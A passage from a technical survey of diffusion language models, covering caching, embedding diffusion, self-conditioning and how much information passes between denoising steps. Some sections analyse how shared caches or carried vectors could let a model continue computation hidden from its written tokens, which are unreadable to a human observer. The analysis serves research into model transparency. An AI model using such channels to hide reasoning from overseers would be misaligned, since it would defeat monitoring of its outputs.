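In another experiment, Dou and Shu swapped the picture during generation. The steps between cache refreshes couldn't use the new picture because they were still using vectors stored from the old one. This shows that a cache can carry content that is no longer in the model's input, although here the content was supplied to the model rather than inferred by it.

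The stale cache changed what the model described without making it measurably less accurate. Dou and Shu checked 50 pairs of descriptions with little overlap and found that half differed in content, not just in wording. A separate blinded comparison on 50 images found no difference in the average number of factual errors (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.17).

These comparisons can't show how much of the change came directly from the cache. Once a stale vector has changed one token, the two runs have different canvases, and the visible tokens can explain much of the later difference. A cleaner test would keep the canvas fixed, load caches from different earlier canvases, and compare the next predictions. He and colleagues come closer by examining which decisions the cache changes. They report that the number of changed positions identifies these decisions better than the age of the cache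 does. Their result concerns the size of the error, but there seems to be no published test of whether a stale cache biases an answer towards something specific from an earlier canvas, such as an erased word.

### Why the cache adds no depth

Even if a cache carries content from step to step, it doesn't allow a longer computation as long as each layer reads only what the same layer stored. The keys and values of layer l come from the output of layer l − 1, and later steps read them only in layer l. Let D(l) be the largest number of layers in any chain that ends at an output of layer l, in any step, without passing through a written token. Every input to layer l, whether fresh or stored, comes from an output of layer l − 1. So

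D(l) ≤ D(l − 1) + 1, with D(0) = 0,

and therefore D(l) ≤ l. In a network of 32 layers, no such chain is longer than 32 layers, even after a thousand steps. The extra vectors in dLLM-Cache don't change this, because they too re-enter at the layer that produced them.

In the earlier example of adding 64 numbers, suppose the network has three layers and each does one round of addition. The first layer produces 32 sums, the second 16 and the third 8. The third layer's cache holds keys and values computed from the 16 sums. The next step can use them only in its own third layer, where it gets the same 8 sums again and has no layer left to continue the addition.

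Refresh rules can create a small exception. *EntropyCache* proposes using the uncertainty of the tokens just written to decide when to refresh the cache. The final output of one step then affects which vectors the next step uses. This passes on only a choice about recomputing, so it can carry very little information.

Rozonover and colleagues instead feed the last layer's hidden states into the first layer of the next step, so every step can add a full pass through the layers to the chain of computation. With 32 layers and 12 steps, that chain could be 384 layers long.

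### Caches shared between different depths

The limit also disappears if a shallow layer can read what a deeper one stored. This can happen in recurrent-depth models, which run the same group of layers several times before generating a token. Huginn, a left-to-right model of this kind, can save memory by letting several of these passes share a cache slot.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) works through a case with ten passes per token and five cache slots. Pass 6 overwrites the slot used by pass 1, so at its own pass 1, the next token reads what the previous token stored at pass 6. It can build on this for five passes and store the result at pass 6 for the token after it. Each token adds five passes to a chain of sequential computation, which can grow to about 5,000 passes over 1,000 tokens, although no token gets more than ten. The written tokens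 could be meaningless filler while the computation continues in the cache.

A trained model doesn't necessarily use such a path. MBaert also gave OpenAI's models long chains of arithmetic with written reasoning switched off. GPT-6 Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and about three times as long on versions of the test designed to rule out statistical shortcuts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that OpenAI hasn't said whether this comparison is of depth per token or over a whole text, but accepts that the test results alone don't prove a shared cache. A model could also do better by using the same number of layers more efficiently.

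A masked diffusion model could have the same kind of path if it ran its layers in a loop and shared a cache between passes. The chain would then grow with the number of denoising steps, even though the cache was meant only to save time or memory.

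## Embedding diffusion: noisy vectors, rounding and clamping

Embedding diffusion began with Diffusion-LM, an 80-million-parameter model that Li, Thickstun and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022). This method usually carries only noisy vectors from one step to the next until the final rounding.

### How Diffusion-LM works

For each training example, the program looks up an embedding x₀ for every token, picks a random step t between 1 and 2,000, and adds Gaussian noise ε:

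x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, where only noise is left. The network receives x_t and predicts the clean embeddings, x̂₀. Training then adjusts the network and the embeddings together to reduce

Σ_t ‖x̂₀(x_t) − x₀‖² + ‖Emb(w) − x̂₀(x₁)‖² − log p(w | x₀),

plus a small term that stops the embeddings from growing too large. The first part is the prediction error over all noise levels. The second ties the final prediction to the embeddings of the actual words w. The third rewards embeddings that the model can turn back into the right words. Without it, training could bring the error to zero by giving every word the same embedding.

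To generate text, the model starts from pure noise at step 2,000 and works backwards. Each step computes

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t x̂₀ + c_t ε,

where ε is fresh noise and, with β_t as the share of noise added at step t,

- a_t = √(1 − β_t) (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_t)
- b_t = √ᾱ_{t−1} β_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)
- c_t² = β_t (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_t).

At the end, rounding picks the most probable word at each position.

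Li and colleagues wanted vectors between steps because they make the text easy to steer. They trained classifiers on the noisy vectors and, at each step, nudged the vectors to raise a classifier's score for the desired property. On matching a given grammatical structure, Diffusion-LM scored 86.0 out of 100, against 17.9 for FUDGE, a method that steers a left-to-right model. The noisy vectors therefore contain enough grammatical information for a classifier to guide the sentence's structure before any word is final.

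### Earlier predictions in the running sum

Applying the update twice shows what the vector retains:

x_{t−2} = a_{t−1} a_t x_t + a_{t−1} b_t x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ + b_{t−1} x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + noise.

The carried vector still contains the prediction from the earlier step, multiplied by a_{t−1}. Over a whole run, this vector is a weighted sum of all past predictions plus noise.

The weights have a simple form. Let S_t = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t), the signal-to-noise ratio at step t. If the run starts from pure noise, the prediction made at step i accounts for a share

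(S_{i−1} − S_i) / S_k

of the signal in x_k. Each prediction's share is the part of the current signal-to-noise ratio that its step added. With Diffusion-LM's noise schedule, the predictions from the first 1,000 steps still make up 41% of the signal after 1,500 steps. After 1,980 steps, they make up 5%.

Other samplers weight the past differently. The deterministic rule from the first section adds no new noise, and the shares follow the square root of S instead of S itself, which gives old predictions more weight. A third kind of sampler throws away x_t and mixes the latest prediction with entirely fresh noise:

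x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε.

In the "milk" and "water" example from the first section, the noise level went from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3. After those two steps, the signal divides as follows.

| Sampler | Share of first prediction | Share of second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 25% | 75% |
| Noisy, keeps part of the old vector | 6% | 94% |
| Fresh noise at every step | 0% | 100% |

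Even in the last row, the first prediction can have an indirect effect, because the network computed the second prediction from a vector that contained the first.

The next step may also be unable to detect a prediction that contributes to the sum. In the second row, switching the first prediction from one word to another whose embedding is 1.4 units away moves the vector by about 0.06, while the noise in each number in the vector has a standard deviation of 0.33. The network would have to combine many such faint differences to get any information from them.

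### Why rounding failed, and what clamping does

In principle, the last denoising steps should bring every vector exactly onto the embedding of one word. In early versions of Diffusion-LM, the vectors often ended up between word embeddings instead. Rounding then had to choose a word for each position separately, which can produce words that don't fit together.

Li and colleagues blame the original training objective, in which the network predicted the next, slightly less noisy vector. That objective penalized vectors that lay between words only at the few steps near the end. They switched to the objective above, in which the network predicts the clean embedding at every step, and found that the model quickly learned to predict the embeddings of single words.

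With clamping, the model replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word embedding before computing the update. Suppose two words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network predicts (0.55, 0.45). The distance is 0.64 to the first and 0.78 to the second, so clamping turns the prediction into (1, 0). This discards the information that the second word was nearly as likely, much as a masked model does when it samples a token.

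Whether the carried vector then holds only one word depends on the sampler. If the previous step's prediction was clamped to (0, 1), the table's weights give a signal in the direction of (0.75, 0.25) for the deterministic sampler and (0.94, 0.06) for the noisy one, so the signal still mixes two words even though each prediction was clamped to one. With fresh noise at every step, the signal is exactly (1, 0), so the step passes on one token per position plus random noise, which is close to the token-only bottleneck of masked diffusion. Li and colleagues describe both kinds of noisy update, and their formula for clamping uses fresh noise.

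The paper's ablation study, which removes or replaces one design choice at a time, found that predicting the clean embedding worked for all embedding lengths. Predicting the noise, as image models often do, worked for short embeddings but collapsed for longer ones. Learned embeddings also beat random ones. The study doesn't include clamping, about which the paper says only that using it from the first step, before the model has settled on any words, does little harm.

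Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of clamping in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, using a model called CDCD. A separate left-to-right model scored the generated text, with lower scores for more predictable text. Clamping lowered the score from 4.39 to 3.88, closer to the 3.39 of real text. But it reduced the variety of the words, measured as entropy, from 7.24 to 6.77, well below the 7.18 of real text. The group judged the result worse overall and left clamping out. Their model also receives its previous prediction as an extra input (self-conditioning). Clamping changed that input too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of clamping the noisy vectors.

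### Predictions as averages: CDCD and Plaid

CDCD chooses words only at the end. Its network outputs a probability for every token, as a masked model does, and is trained with the usual loss for predicting tokens. However, the sampler needs a direction in which to move the vector. This direction, called the score, points from the current vector towards regions where noisy text is more likely.

If the clean embedding were known to be e, the score at a vector x with noise of standard deviation t would be (e − x)/t². The network doesn't know e, but it has a probability p_i for each possible embedding e_i. Score interpolation averages the corresponding scores:

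Σ_i p_i (e_i − x)/t² = (x̂₀ − x)/t², with x̂₀ = Σ_i p_i e_i.

The prediction x̂₀ is thus a soft embedding. A simple deterministic step then follows the same rule as in the first section.

Training with a squared-error loss alone would collapse all the embeddings into one point. CDCD's token loss instead pushes them apart without limit, because distant embeddings are easier to tell apart in noise, so Dieleman and colleagues fix their length.

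Plaid, by Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, also predicts a soft embedding but trains on a bound on the text's likelihood:

−log p(text) ≤ L_prior + L_decode + L_denoise.

The first term measures how far the noisiest vectors are from pure noise. The second penalizes failure to recover the right tokens from the almost clean vectors at the end. The third adds up the squared prediction errors over all noise levels, each multiplied by half the rate at which the signal-to-noise ratio changes at that level. The same quantity sets a prediction's share in the noisy sampler's running sum, so training penalizes an error in proportion to its later weight in the carried vector.

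Because the bound covers the actual tokens, Plaid can learn its embeddings without an extra constraint. At equal training compute, its loss was 3.89, compared with 4.54 with fixed embeddings and 4.25 when the network predicted vectors directly instead of averaging embeddings (lower is better). Gulrajani and Hashimoto found that short embeddings worked best, and they used only 16 numbers per token.

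Plaid computes part of each token's score without the network, using a formula that compares the noisy vector with every embedding and raises the scores of the tokens closest to it. The network then only has to predict what the rest of the passage implies. If an earlier prediction has moved the vector towards a token's embedding, the formula therefore raises that token's score directly.

### How much can pass through the noise

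Claude Shannon's formula for a signal in Gaussian noise gives an upper limit on the information in a noisy vector:

½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits per dimension,

where the ratio compares the average squares of signal and noise in each number. CDCD scales its embeddings so that the signal's average square is 1. Its vectors have 256 dimensions, and its noise has a standard deviation between 1 and 300.

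| Standard deviation of the noise | Limit per dimension (bits) | Limit per position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 128 |
| 3.4 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 0.000008 | 0.002 |

CDCD's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 15 bits. At the lowest noise level, the noisy vector can carry far more than 15 bits, and Dieleman and colleagues report that the network can recover every token. At a standard deviation of 10, the vector alone gives little information about which token it came from. Dieleman notes that most noise levels destroy either almost none or almost all of the information about a token, so training and sampling should concentrate on the narrow range in between.

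The limit applies directly to the sampler that draws all its noise afresh, because the whole prediction has to pass through that noise. In the noisy sampler that keeps part of the old vector, a new prediction competes only with the noise added in the same step. The coefficients above then give a limit of

½ log₂(1 + S_{t−1} − S_t) bits per dimension

for what one step's prediction can pass to the next. Suppose 100 steps raise the ratio from 0 to 1 in equal amounts. Each step can pass on at most 0.007 bits per dimension, or about 470 bits over 256 positions of 256 dimensions. A masked model that fills four of 256 positions in a step adds at most 95 bits.

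A deterministic sampler adds no noise at each step, so the precision of the arithmetic, not Shannon's formula, limits how much information a vector can carry to the next step. Plaid, for instance, computes with 64-bit numbers outside its transformer layers and 16-bit numbers inside them. But in a deterministic sampler, the prompt, the network and the starting noise determine every later vector.

These limits determine how much information could get through, but training does little to make the network use the spare capacity. The noisy vectors in training come from real text and random noise, not from an earlier step of the model, so apart from self-conditioning, no step learns to leave useful information for a later one. The current vector also determines an ideal network's output, because the best prediction is the average of the clean embeddings given that vector. The network therefore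 passes on its current estimate of the text. That estimate can still include tentative words at positions where the reasoning will later appear, and the next step can build on them before they are settled.

Dieleman describes diffusion sampling without self-conditioning as stateless, since each step depends only on the current canvas and the network takes the whole canvas as input. A person following the run, however, sees only lists of numbers. In CDCD and Plaid, a developer can print each position's most probable token after every step, but this shows only the latest prediction, not the older ones in the running sum.

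### When old predictions do harm

The running sum can also preserve mistakes. *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data* (Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an artificial language of 16 tokens, whose rules allow only 16,384 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible eight-token sequences. The language is small enough to compute the ideal prediction exactly. The usual noisy sampler always produced a valid sequence with ideal predictions, but did so only 79% of the time with a trained network.

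Runs that would succeed and runs that would fail looked alike until 40% to 50% of the schedule remained. Around that point, the likely noisy vectors split into many separate clusters, one for each group of possible sequences. A run that drifts between clusters gives the network inputs that were very rare in training, and the network can't return it to a cluster.

Shabalin and colleagues tested when the outcome becomes fixed by stopping runs partway and finishing each one several times with different noise. With 40% of the schedule left, enough attempts produced at least one valid continuation for nearly every run. With 5% left, extra attempts didn't help. By then the carried vector had fixed the outcome, although the model had not yet output a token.

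They then compared the usual noisy update with one that redraws all the noise. The usual update keeps the new vector close to the old one, which helps when the current prediction is right but hurts when it is wrong. Redrawing the noise removes this direct trace of earlier predictions. It moved the vector further and repaired more of the wrong predictions, but it damaged a few of the right ones and made the output less varied. In this small language, switching to fresh noise when about 40% of the schedule remained produced more valid sequences than using either update throughout.

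### The models of 2025 and 2026

Most newer continuous models still choose tokens only at the end. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) averages embeddings as CDCD does and moves the vectors with a deterministic sampler. After the last step, it runs the network once more and takes the most probable token at each position. *ELF* (2026) also works with embeddings, but it doesn't predict tokens along the way and so produces no intermediate word probabilities, according to *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (Ollu and Komodakis, 2026).

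| Model | What each prediction contributes to the next vector | When it chooses tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM with clamping | The embedding of one word | At every step |
| CDCD, Plaid, LangFlow | An average of token embeddings | At the end |
| ELF | A predicted embedding | At the end |
| CoBit | Predicted values for the bits of a token's code | At the end |

The rounding problem of 2022 persists in some recent models. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) points out that these models finish away from the token embeddings and need a trained decoding step, and it proposes a method that provably ends on the embeddings. Rounding only once, at the end, allows very short runs. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) reduces a Plaid-type model to a few steps, or even to a single step, in which case there is no carried state.

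Ollu and Komodakis add a second set of vectors to CoBit, a model that represents each token as a string of bits. Each new vector represents one of 16 groups of related tokens. The model denoises both sets together and discards the group vectors at the end. Adding the group vectors improved the text when the groups were meaningful, but not when they were random.

How these models compare with masked ones depends on the measure. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, trained both kinds under the same conditions. The compute gap to left-to-right models was 20-fold for the updated Plaid, as mentioned in the first section, and 14-fold for MDLM, a masked model. At a fixed small size, though, Plaid reached a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, slightly better than MDLM's 23.1. The left-to-right model reached 17.5.

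Other studies measure generative perplexity, which is how predictable the generated text is to a separate language model. Repetitive text scores well on this measure, so Ollu and Komodakis compare models whose text has nearly the same variety of words. Their table includes these models, all with about 130 million parameters. The GSM8K column gives the percentage accuracy of versions trained on mathematics problems.

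| Model | Type | Generative perplexity on web text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Masked | 66.2 | about 33 |
| Duo | Uniform-state | 63.3 | about 36 |
| LangFlow | Continuous | 60.1 | not given |
| CoBit | Continuous | 71.1 | 25.4 |
| CoBit with group vectors | Continuous | 50.4 | 27.4 |

The best continuous model writes more predictable text than the masked model, but the masked model solves more problems. Generative perplexity is also a poor guide when scores are already good. On a collection of single sentences, CoBit with group vectors scored 49.4, better (lower) than the 53.1 of real text. LangFlow's results are similarly mixed. It beats MDLM in the table, but when Yang and colleagues measured how well it predicts real text, its perplexity was 32.2, far worse than MDLM's.

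None of these scores shows whether a model reasons in its noisy vectors without writing the reasoning out. Chen and colleagues report that LangFlow beats discrete diffusion models at Sudoku, but the finished grid doesn't show how the model reached it. LangFlow could do better because it keeps several candidates open in each cell, which doesn't require a long hidden calculation.

Clamping with fresh noise is a more direct test because it removes everything from the carried vector except one token per position. If a model solved fewer problems with clamping, it would have been relying on more than those tokens. The extra information could still be ordinary uncertainty about the next word, so the test would also have to compare problems that need long calculations with problems that don't. The clamping experiment on CDCD measured only fluency and variety.

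## Self-conditioning: feeding the last prediction back in

At each step of embedding diffusion, the network predicts the clean text, and the sampler moves the noisy vectors part of the way towards that prediction, then discards it. Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) considered this wasteful, so in *Analog Bits* they gave the network its last prediction as an extra input at the next step. They called this self-conditioning, and most of the recent continuous language models use it.

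Without self-conditioning, the running sum described in the last section still keeps a share of the prediction. But the sampler mixes that share with the old vector and random noise, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *SeqDiffuSeq* that this loses part of the information. They suggest that direct access to the last prediction may let the network refine it instead of starting from scratch.

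### The extra input

An ordinary diffusion network computes its prediction as f(x_t, t), from the noisy vectors x_t and the noise level t. With self-conditioning it computes

f(x_t, x̃₀, t),

where x̃₀ is the prediction from the previous step. The simplest implementation places the two vectors for each position side by side, which doubles the width of the input and adds almost nothing to the cost of generation. The first step has no earlier prediction, so its extra input is all zeros.

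In the "milk" and "water" example from the first section, the network would receive the following vectors at the fourth position, assuming the extra input did not change its predictions.

| Step | Noisy vector | Extra input | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.60, 0.90) | (0, 0) | (0.90, 0.30) |
| 2 | (−0.10, 0.70) | (0.90, 0.30) | (0.95, 0.15) |
| 3 | (0.425, 0.425) | (0.95, 0.15) | (1.00, 0.00) |

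The extra input contains no noise, so the limit from Shannon's formula doesn't apply to it. It also holds only the last prediction, not a running sum of them. By the third step, the prediction (0.90, 0.30) is no longer in the extra input, and only its effects on the noisy vector and the second prediction remain.

The form of the extra input depends on what the network predicts. Chen and colleagues tested a model that represents each token or pixel value as a string of bits and treats the bits as ordinary numbers, so its extra input is one number per bit. CDCD feeds back a soft embedding, as DiffusionGemma does, and a model called TESS feeds back a distribution over the vocabulary.

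### Training with two runs

Training needs a previous prediction for every example. The obvious way to get one is to generate text from pure noise down to the chosen noise level, but with 2,000 steps that takes about 1,000 runs of the network for an average example. Chen and colleagues found a much cheaper substitute:

1. Pick a noise level t and make the noisy vectors x_t directly from a real text.
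2. With a probability of about one half, set the extra input to zero and train the network as usual.
3. Otherwise, run the network once with a zero input, treat the resulting prediction as fixed, and feed it into a second run on the same x_t. Train only the second run.

On average, this minimizes

½ ‖f(x_t, 0, t) − x₀‖² + ½ ‖f(x_t, sg[f(x_t, 0, t)], t) − x₀‖²,

where x₀ is the clean text and sg marks the stop-gradient. The first half prepares the network for the first step of generation and also makes its zero-input predictions good enough to use in the second half.

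In a training update, the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so an extra forward pass on half the examples should add about a sixth to the total. Chen and colleagues report an increase of less than 25%, and Dieleman and colleagues measured 10% to 15% for CDCD.

The stop-gradient determines what the network can learn from this. If z is the first prediction and θ stands for the network's weights, the second prediction changes with the weights in two ways:

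∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂z)(∂z/∂θ).

The first term teaches the network to make better use of a given z. The second would teach it to produce a z that is more useful to the next run, but the stop-gradient removes this term. The network therefore learns to use its earlier predictions, but it is trained only to make those predictions accurate.

Training also differs from generation in where x̃₀ comes from. In generation, it comes from the previous, noisier step, which itself received a prediction from the step before it. In training, it always comes from a run at the current noise level whose own x̃₀ input was zero, so the network is never trained on a chain of more than two runs.

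### Results on text

Strudel, Tallec and colleagues (2022) tested the method on web text in *Self-conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation*. Their training differs slightly because it scores the output of both runs. They compared models with and without self-conditioning in three vector spaces, using a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters to score the generated text. Real text scored 1.81 (lower is better).

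| What the model denoises | Score without self-conditioning | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 7.01 | 6.05 |
| Random token embeddings | 6.80 | 5.31 |
| Embeddings from a trained language model | 5.66 | 4.57 |

The variety of words fell by at most 0.6% in any row, so repetition doesn't explain the gains. The samples improved too. With random embeddings alone, the model wrote strings of loosely related words. With self-conditioning, it wrote grammatical sentences that still made little sense together. Only the version with both self-conditioning and trained embeddings stayed on topic for a whole paragraph.

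Shabalin and colleagues later questioned the probability of one half, which most groups had copied from the original method. Because every generation step except the first receives a real prediction, they used the two-run version for 95% of training examples. They scored the results with Mauve, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones (higher is better). TEncDM is a diffusion model that denoises vectors from BERT, an older language model.

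| Model and data | No self-conditioning | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM, short stories | 16.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion-LM, Wikipedia | 1.2 | 12.1 | 27.8 |
| TEncDM with BERT's token embeddings, short stories | 12.5 | 56.1 | 77.7 |
| TEncDM with BERT's token embeddings, Wikipedia | 3.1 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| TEncDM with BERT's context-dependent vectors, short stories | 67.1 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
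| TEncDM with BERT's context-dependent vectors, Wikipedia | 70.1 | 87.3 | 90.1 |

Training took 1.13 times as long at 0.95 as at 0.5, matching the estimate above: (1 + 0.95/3)/(1 + 0.5/3) ≈ 1.13. Newer models use lower values than 0.95. According to Ollu and Komodakis, CoBit and ELF use 0.5, and LangFlow uses 0.25.

### When the network copies its old guess

On the second pass of a training step, the network receives a noisy vector and a guess at the clean vector, made from that same noisy vector. Late in training the guess is often nearly right, so copying it gives a low loss. *Text Diffusion with Reinforced Conditioning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network therefore learns to ignore the noisy vector, and calls this degradation.

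They used BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text, to track how much the second run improved on the first. The improvement grew early in training and then shrank. They also replaced the inputs of a trained model, using the correct answer or pure noise for the old prediction, and the correct answer, pure noise or zeros for the noisy vector. Output quality depended almost entirely on the old prediction. When that was noise, even using the correct answer as the noisy vector made little difference.

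The swap probably exaggerates the problem. Training never pairs a clean vector with a prediction made of pure noise, so it doesn't teach the network how to handle such a pair, and copying a correct answer is the right response anyway. The shrinking improvement during training is better evidence, although the improvement would also shrink if the first run had become good enough to leave little to correct.

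Copying the last prediction does more damage in generation than in training. The first prediction is poor because it comes from pure noise. A network that mostly copies will carry that prediction from step to step, and the noisy vectors that should correct it will have little effect.

Liu and colleagues' repair is to reward the second run for improving on the first. The reward is

A = BLEU(second prediction) − BLEU(first prediction),

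cut off at a fixed maximum and minimum. Training raises the probability of the correct text in proportion to A, so a mere copy earns nothing. Their model, TREC, outperformed earlier diffusion models on translation, paraphrasing and question generation. It also uses a new noise schedule, however, so its overall scores don't isolate the effect of the reward.

### When the old guess is out of date

Chen and colleagues noticed in 2022 that training uses a prediction from the current noise level, whereas generation uses one from an earlier level. With few steps, the two levels are far apart. *FastDiSS* (Nguyen-Cong, Kieu and Thanh-Tung, 2026) examines this mismatch in German-to-English translation, comparing ordinary self-conditioning with a version that makes a new estimate at the current noise level before each prediction. The ordinary version clearly lost quality with few steps. The other version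 lost only a little when the number of steps fell from 20 to 5, but it runs the network twice per step.

To avoid the second run, Nguyen-Cong and colleagues make the training guess worse on purpose. The first training run gets a noisier version of the text than the second:

x′_t = α_t λ_t x₀ + σ_t √(1 + γ_t²) ε.

Here α_t and σ_t are the usual signal and noise levels. λ_t, between 0.90 and 0.95, weakens the signal, and γ_t, between 0.15 and 0.35, strengthens the noise. These settings lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 10% to 11% at every noise level, so the first run produces roughly the guess the model would have made at an earlier step. A second change adds noise to tokens that the model already predicts correctly, to keep training from becoming too easy.

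With both changes, the model scored 32.5 BLEU on German-to-English translation in five steps and 32.8 in 20. An older diffusion model, DiffuSeq, had scored 29.4 in 2,000 steps, and a left-to-right model scored 33.6. All three diffusion results come from choosing the best of ten candidate translations.

Using too many steps can also make the output worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' image experiments, each brightness value had a random bit code, so similar values no longer had similar codes. FID, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely, rose from 8.8 with 100 steps to 38 with 400 and 58 with 1,000, and the images became too smooth. With two other codes that were more orderly, FID stayed near 5 even with 1,000 steps.

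They tried two repairs. One feeds back a moving average of all past predictions instead of only the last one. The other carries no prediction between steps, but runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two results. On the random code, the best FID was 8.76 with ordinary self-conditioning, 8.51 with the moving average and 7.87 with no carried prediction. On the other two codes, carrying the last prediction worked slightly better than making a new one each time, so the benefit is small and depends on the data.

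### Why it helps with text

Shabalin and colleagues connect self-conditioning to the failure described in the last section, in which noisy vectors drift between the clusters that correspond to possible texts. In their tests on an artificial language of 16 tokens, predictions changed less from step to step in successful runs than in failed ones during the final 40% of the noise schedule. Self-conditioning reduced these changes further and produced more valid sequences, though less varied ones.

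They suggest that the old prediction acts as an anchor. If an unlucky draw of noise pushes the vector between clusters, the network can still use the old prediction. They report that self-conditioning brought no benefit for continuous images, and their explanation is that images don't need this anchor because possible images form a continuous range with no empty gaps.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite on small photographs with ordinary continuous pixel values. Self-conditioning improved FID from 11.05 to 6.43 when the network predicted the clean image, and from 5.58 to 4.15 when it predicted the noise. Both results used a fast sampler with 30 runs of the network. These are large gains, so keeping vectors out of gaps between texts can't be the only way self-conditioning helps. Giving the network its previous prediction may improve its next one for any kind of data.

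The results for TEncDM still support part of Shabalin and colleagues' explanation. BERT's context-dependent vectors vary smoothly with the surrounding text, which leaves fewer gaps than token embeddings do. In the table above, self-conditioning adds 14 to 20 points with the context-dependent vectors and 41 to 65 points with the token embeddings. But the models using context-dependent vectors also start from much higher scores, so they have less room to improve.

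The benefit of self-conditioning also depends on the task. It helped clearly with summarizing news articles, less with writing code from a description, and hardly at all with translation and paraphrasing. Shabalin and colleagues attribute the small effect on the last two to the source sentence, which restricts the possible outputs so tightly that the network predicts well even from an unusual vector. The copying that Liu and colleagues found on such tasks could be another reason.

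### How far it is a memory

An ideal network would ignore the extra input. In training, the old prediction is computed from x_t, so it contains no information about the text beyond what is in x_t. In generation, it is computed from an earlier vector, but under the forward process that vector is x_t with more noise added, so the prediction still adds no information. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows*, proved that the training objective has the same ideal solution with or without self-conditioning. The extra input can still save computation, as could the hidden states that masked models discard.

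Yoo and colleagues then tested whether real models need the prediction from the previous step. They kept the noisy vector fixed and fed the prediction back repeatedly:

z_{j+1} = f(x_t, z_j, t).

Suppose each pass multiplies the difference between any two starting points by at most η, where η is less than 1. After j passes, at most η^j of the difference remains, so with enough passes all starting points converge to the same prediction. If η is 0.5, ten passes leave at most about 0.1% of the difference. Trained networks don't have to behave this way, but the predictions of ELF and LangFlow moved towards a fixed point. As the number of passes grew, the generated text became more predictable, while the variety of words stayed about the same.

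With one pass per step, as in ordinary self-conditioning, starting from the previous step's prediction gave better text than starting from zeros. With 100 passes per step, the two starting points did equally well. The previous prediction had only saved the network computation that it could redo from the current noisy vector.

A model can do a lot of computation in a hundred passes, so this result alone doesn't show that the head start was small. Yoo and colleagues also trained a version of ELF without self-conditioning to jump straight to the fixed point. With 32 steps, it wrote text as good as the original model's. It still carried noisy vectors from step to step, though, and these contain traces of earlier predictions. Both experiments measured only the fluency and variety of web text, so the results might differ on problems that need a long calculation.

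Because the fed-back vector is a prediction of the final text, it can easily represent uncertainty between competing words, as (0.90, 0.30) does for "milk" and "water", but it is worse at recording which words belong together. If a model gives equal probability to "she sells" and "they sell", it feeds back an even mixture of "she" and "they" at one position and of "sells" and "sell" at the next. It would feed back the same vectors if "she sell" and "they sells" were just as likely.

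Intermediate results are even harder to store. Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 12 − 7. If the solution will include the line "3 × 12 = 36", the prediction can contain "36" at that position while the canvas is still mostly noise. The next step can then subtract 7 from it before "36" appears in the text.

If the model should write only "29", the output has no position for 36. The network might still give "36" some probability as a possible answer because it is only halfway through the calculation. Since 36 is a plausible guess, the prediction passes this intermediate result to the second training run, which can learn to subtract 7 from it.

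A network could also learn to store 36 by giving "36" a 1% probability as a signal to the next step. With the usual loss for predicting tokens, lowering the probability of the correct answer from 100% to 99% would add only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss. But the stop-gradient keeps any later benefit from reaching the run that produced the signal, so training penalizes the signal slightly and never rewards it. The same obstacle applies to Loopholing, which uses the two-run method to pass on hidden states, although a hidden state doesn't have to take the form of a prediction.

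## Passing distributions over the vocabulary

Self-conditioning usually passes the next step an average vector computed from the predicted token probabilities. Some models instead denoise the distribution itself, and others blend it into the masked positions.

The set of all probability distributions over a vocabulary is called a simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens, it is a triangle. Each corner gives one token all the probability, and a distribution such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies inside. LLaDA's simplex has about 126,000 corners, and when a masked model writes a token, it replaces its predicted distribution with one of the corners.

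### Diffusion over logits

Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, add noise to logits, which can take any value, and let the softmax turn the result into probabilities. For each token in a training text, the program does the following:

1. It builds a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, +K for the right token and −K for all the others.
2. It adds Gaussian noise: s_t = √ᾱ_t s₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) K ε.
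3. It applies the softmax and feeds the network the soft embedding of the resulting probabilities.

The network then predicts the original token and learns from the usual token loss.

Han and colleagues call the starting vector "almost-one-hot", meaning that one token has nearly all the probability, but whether it does depends on K. *TESS* (Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) sets K to 5, which makes the right token e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as any other single token. Its network started from RoBERTa, which has about 50,000 tokens, so the other tokens together have about 70% of the probability before any noise is added. They share it evenly, so the right token still stands out clearly.

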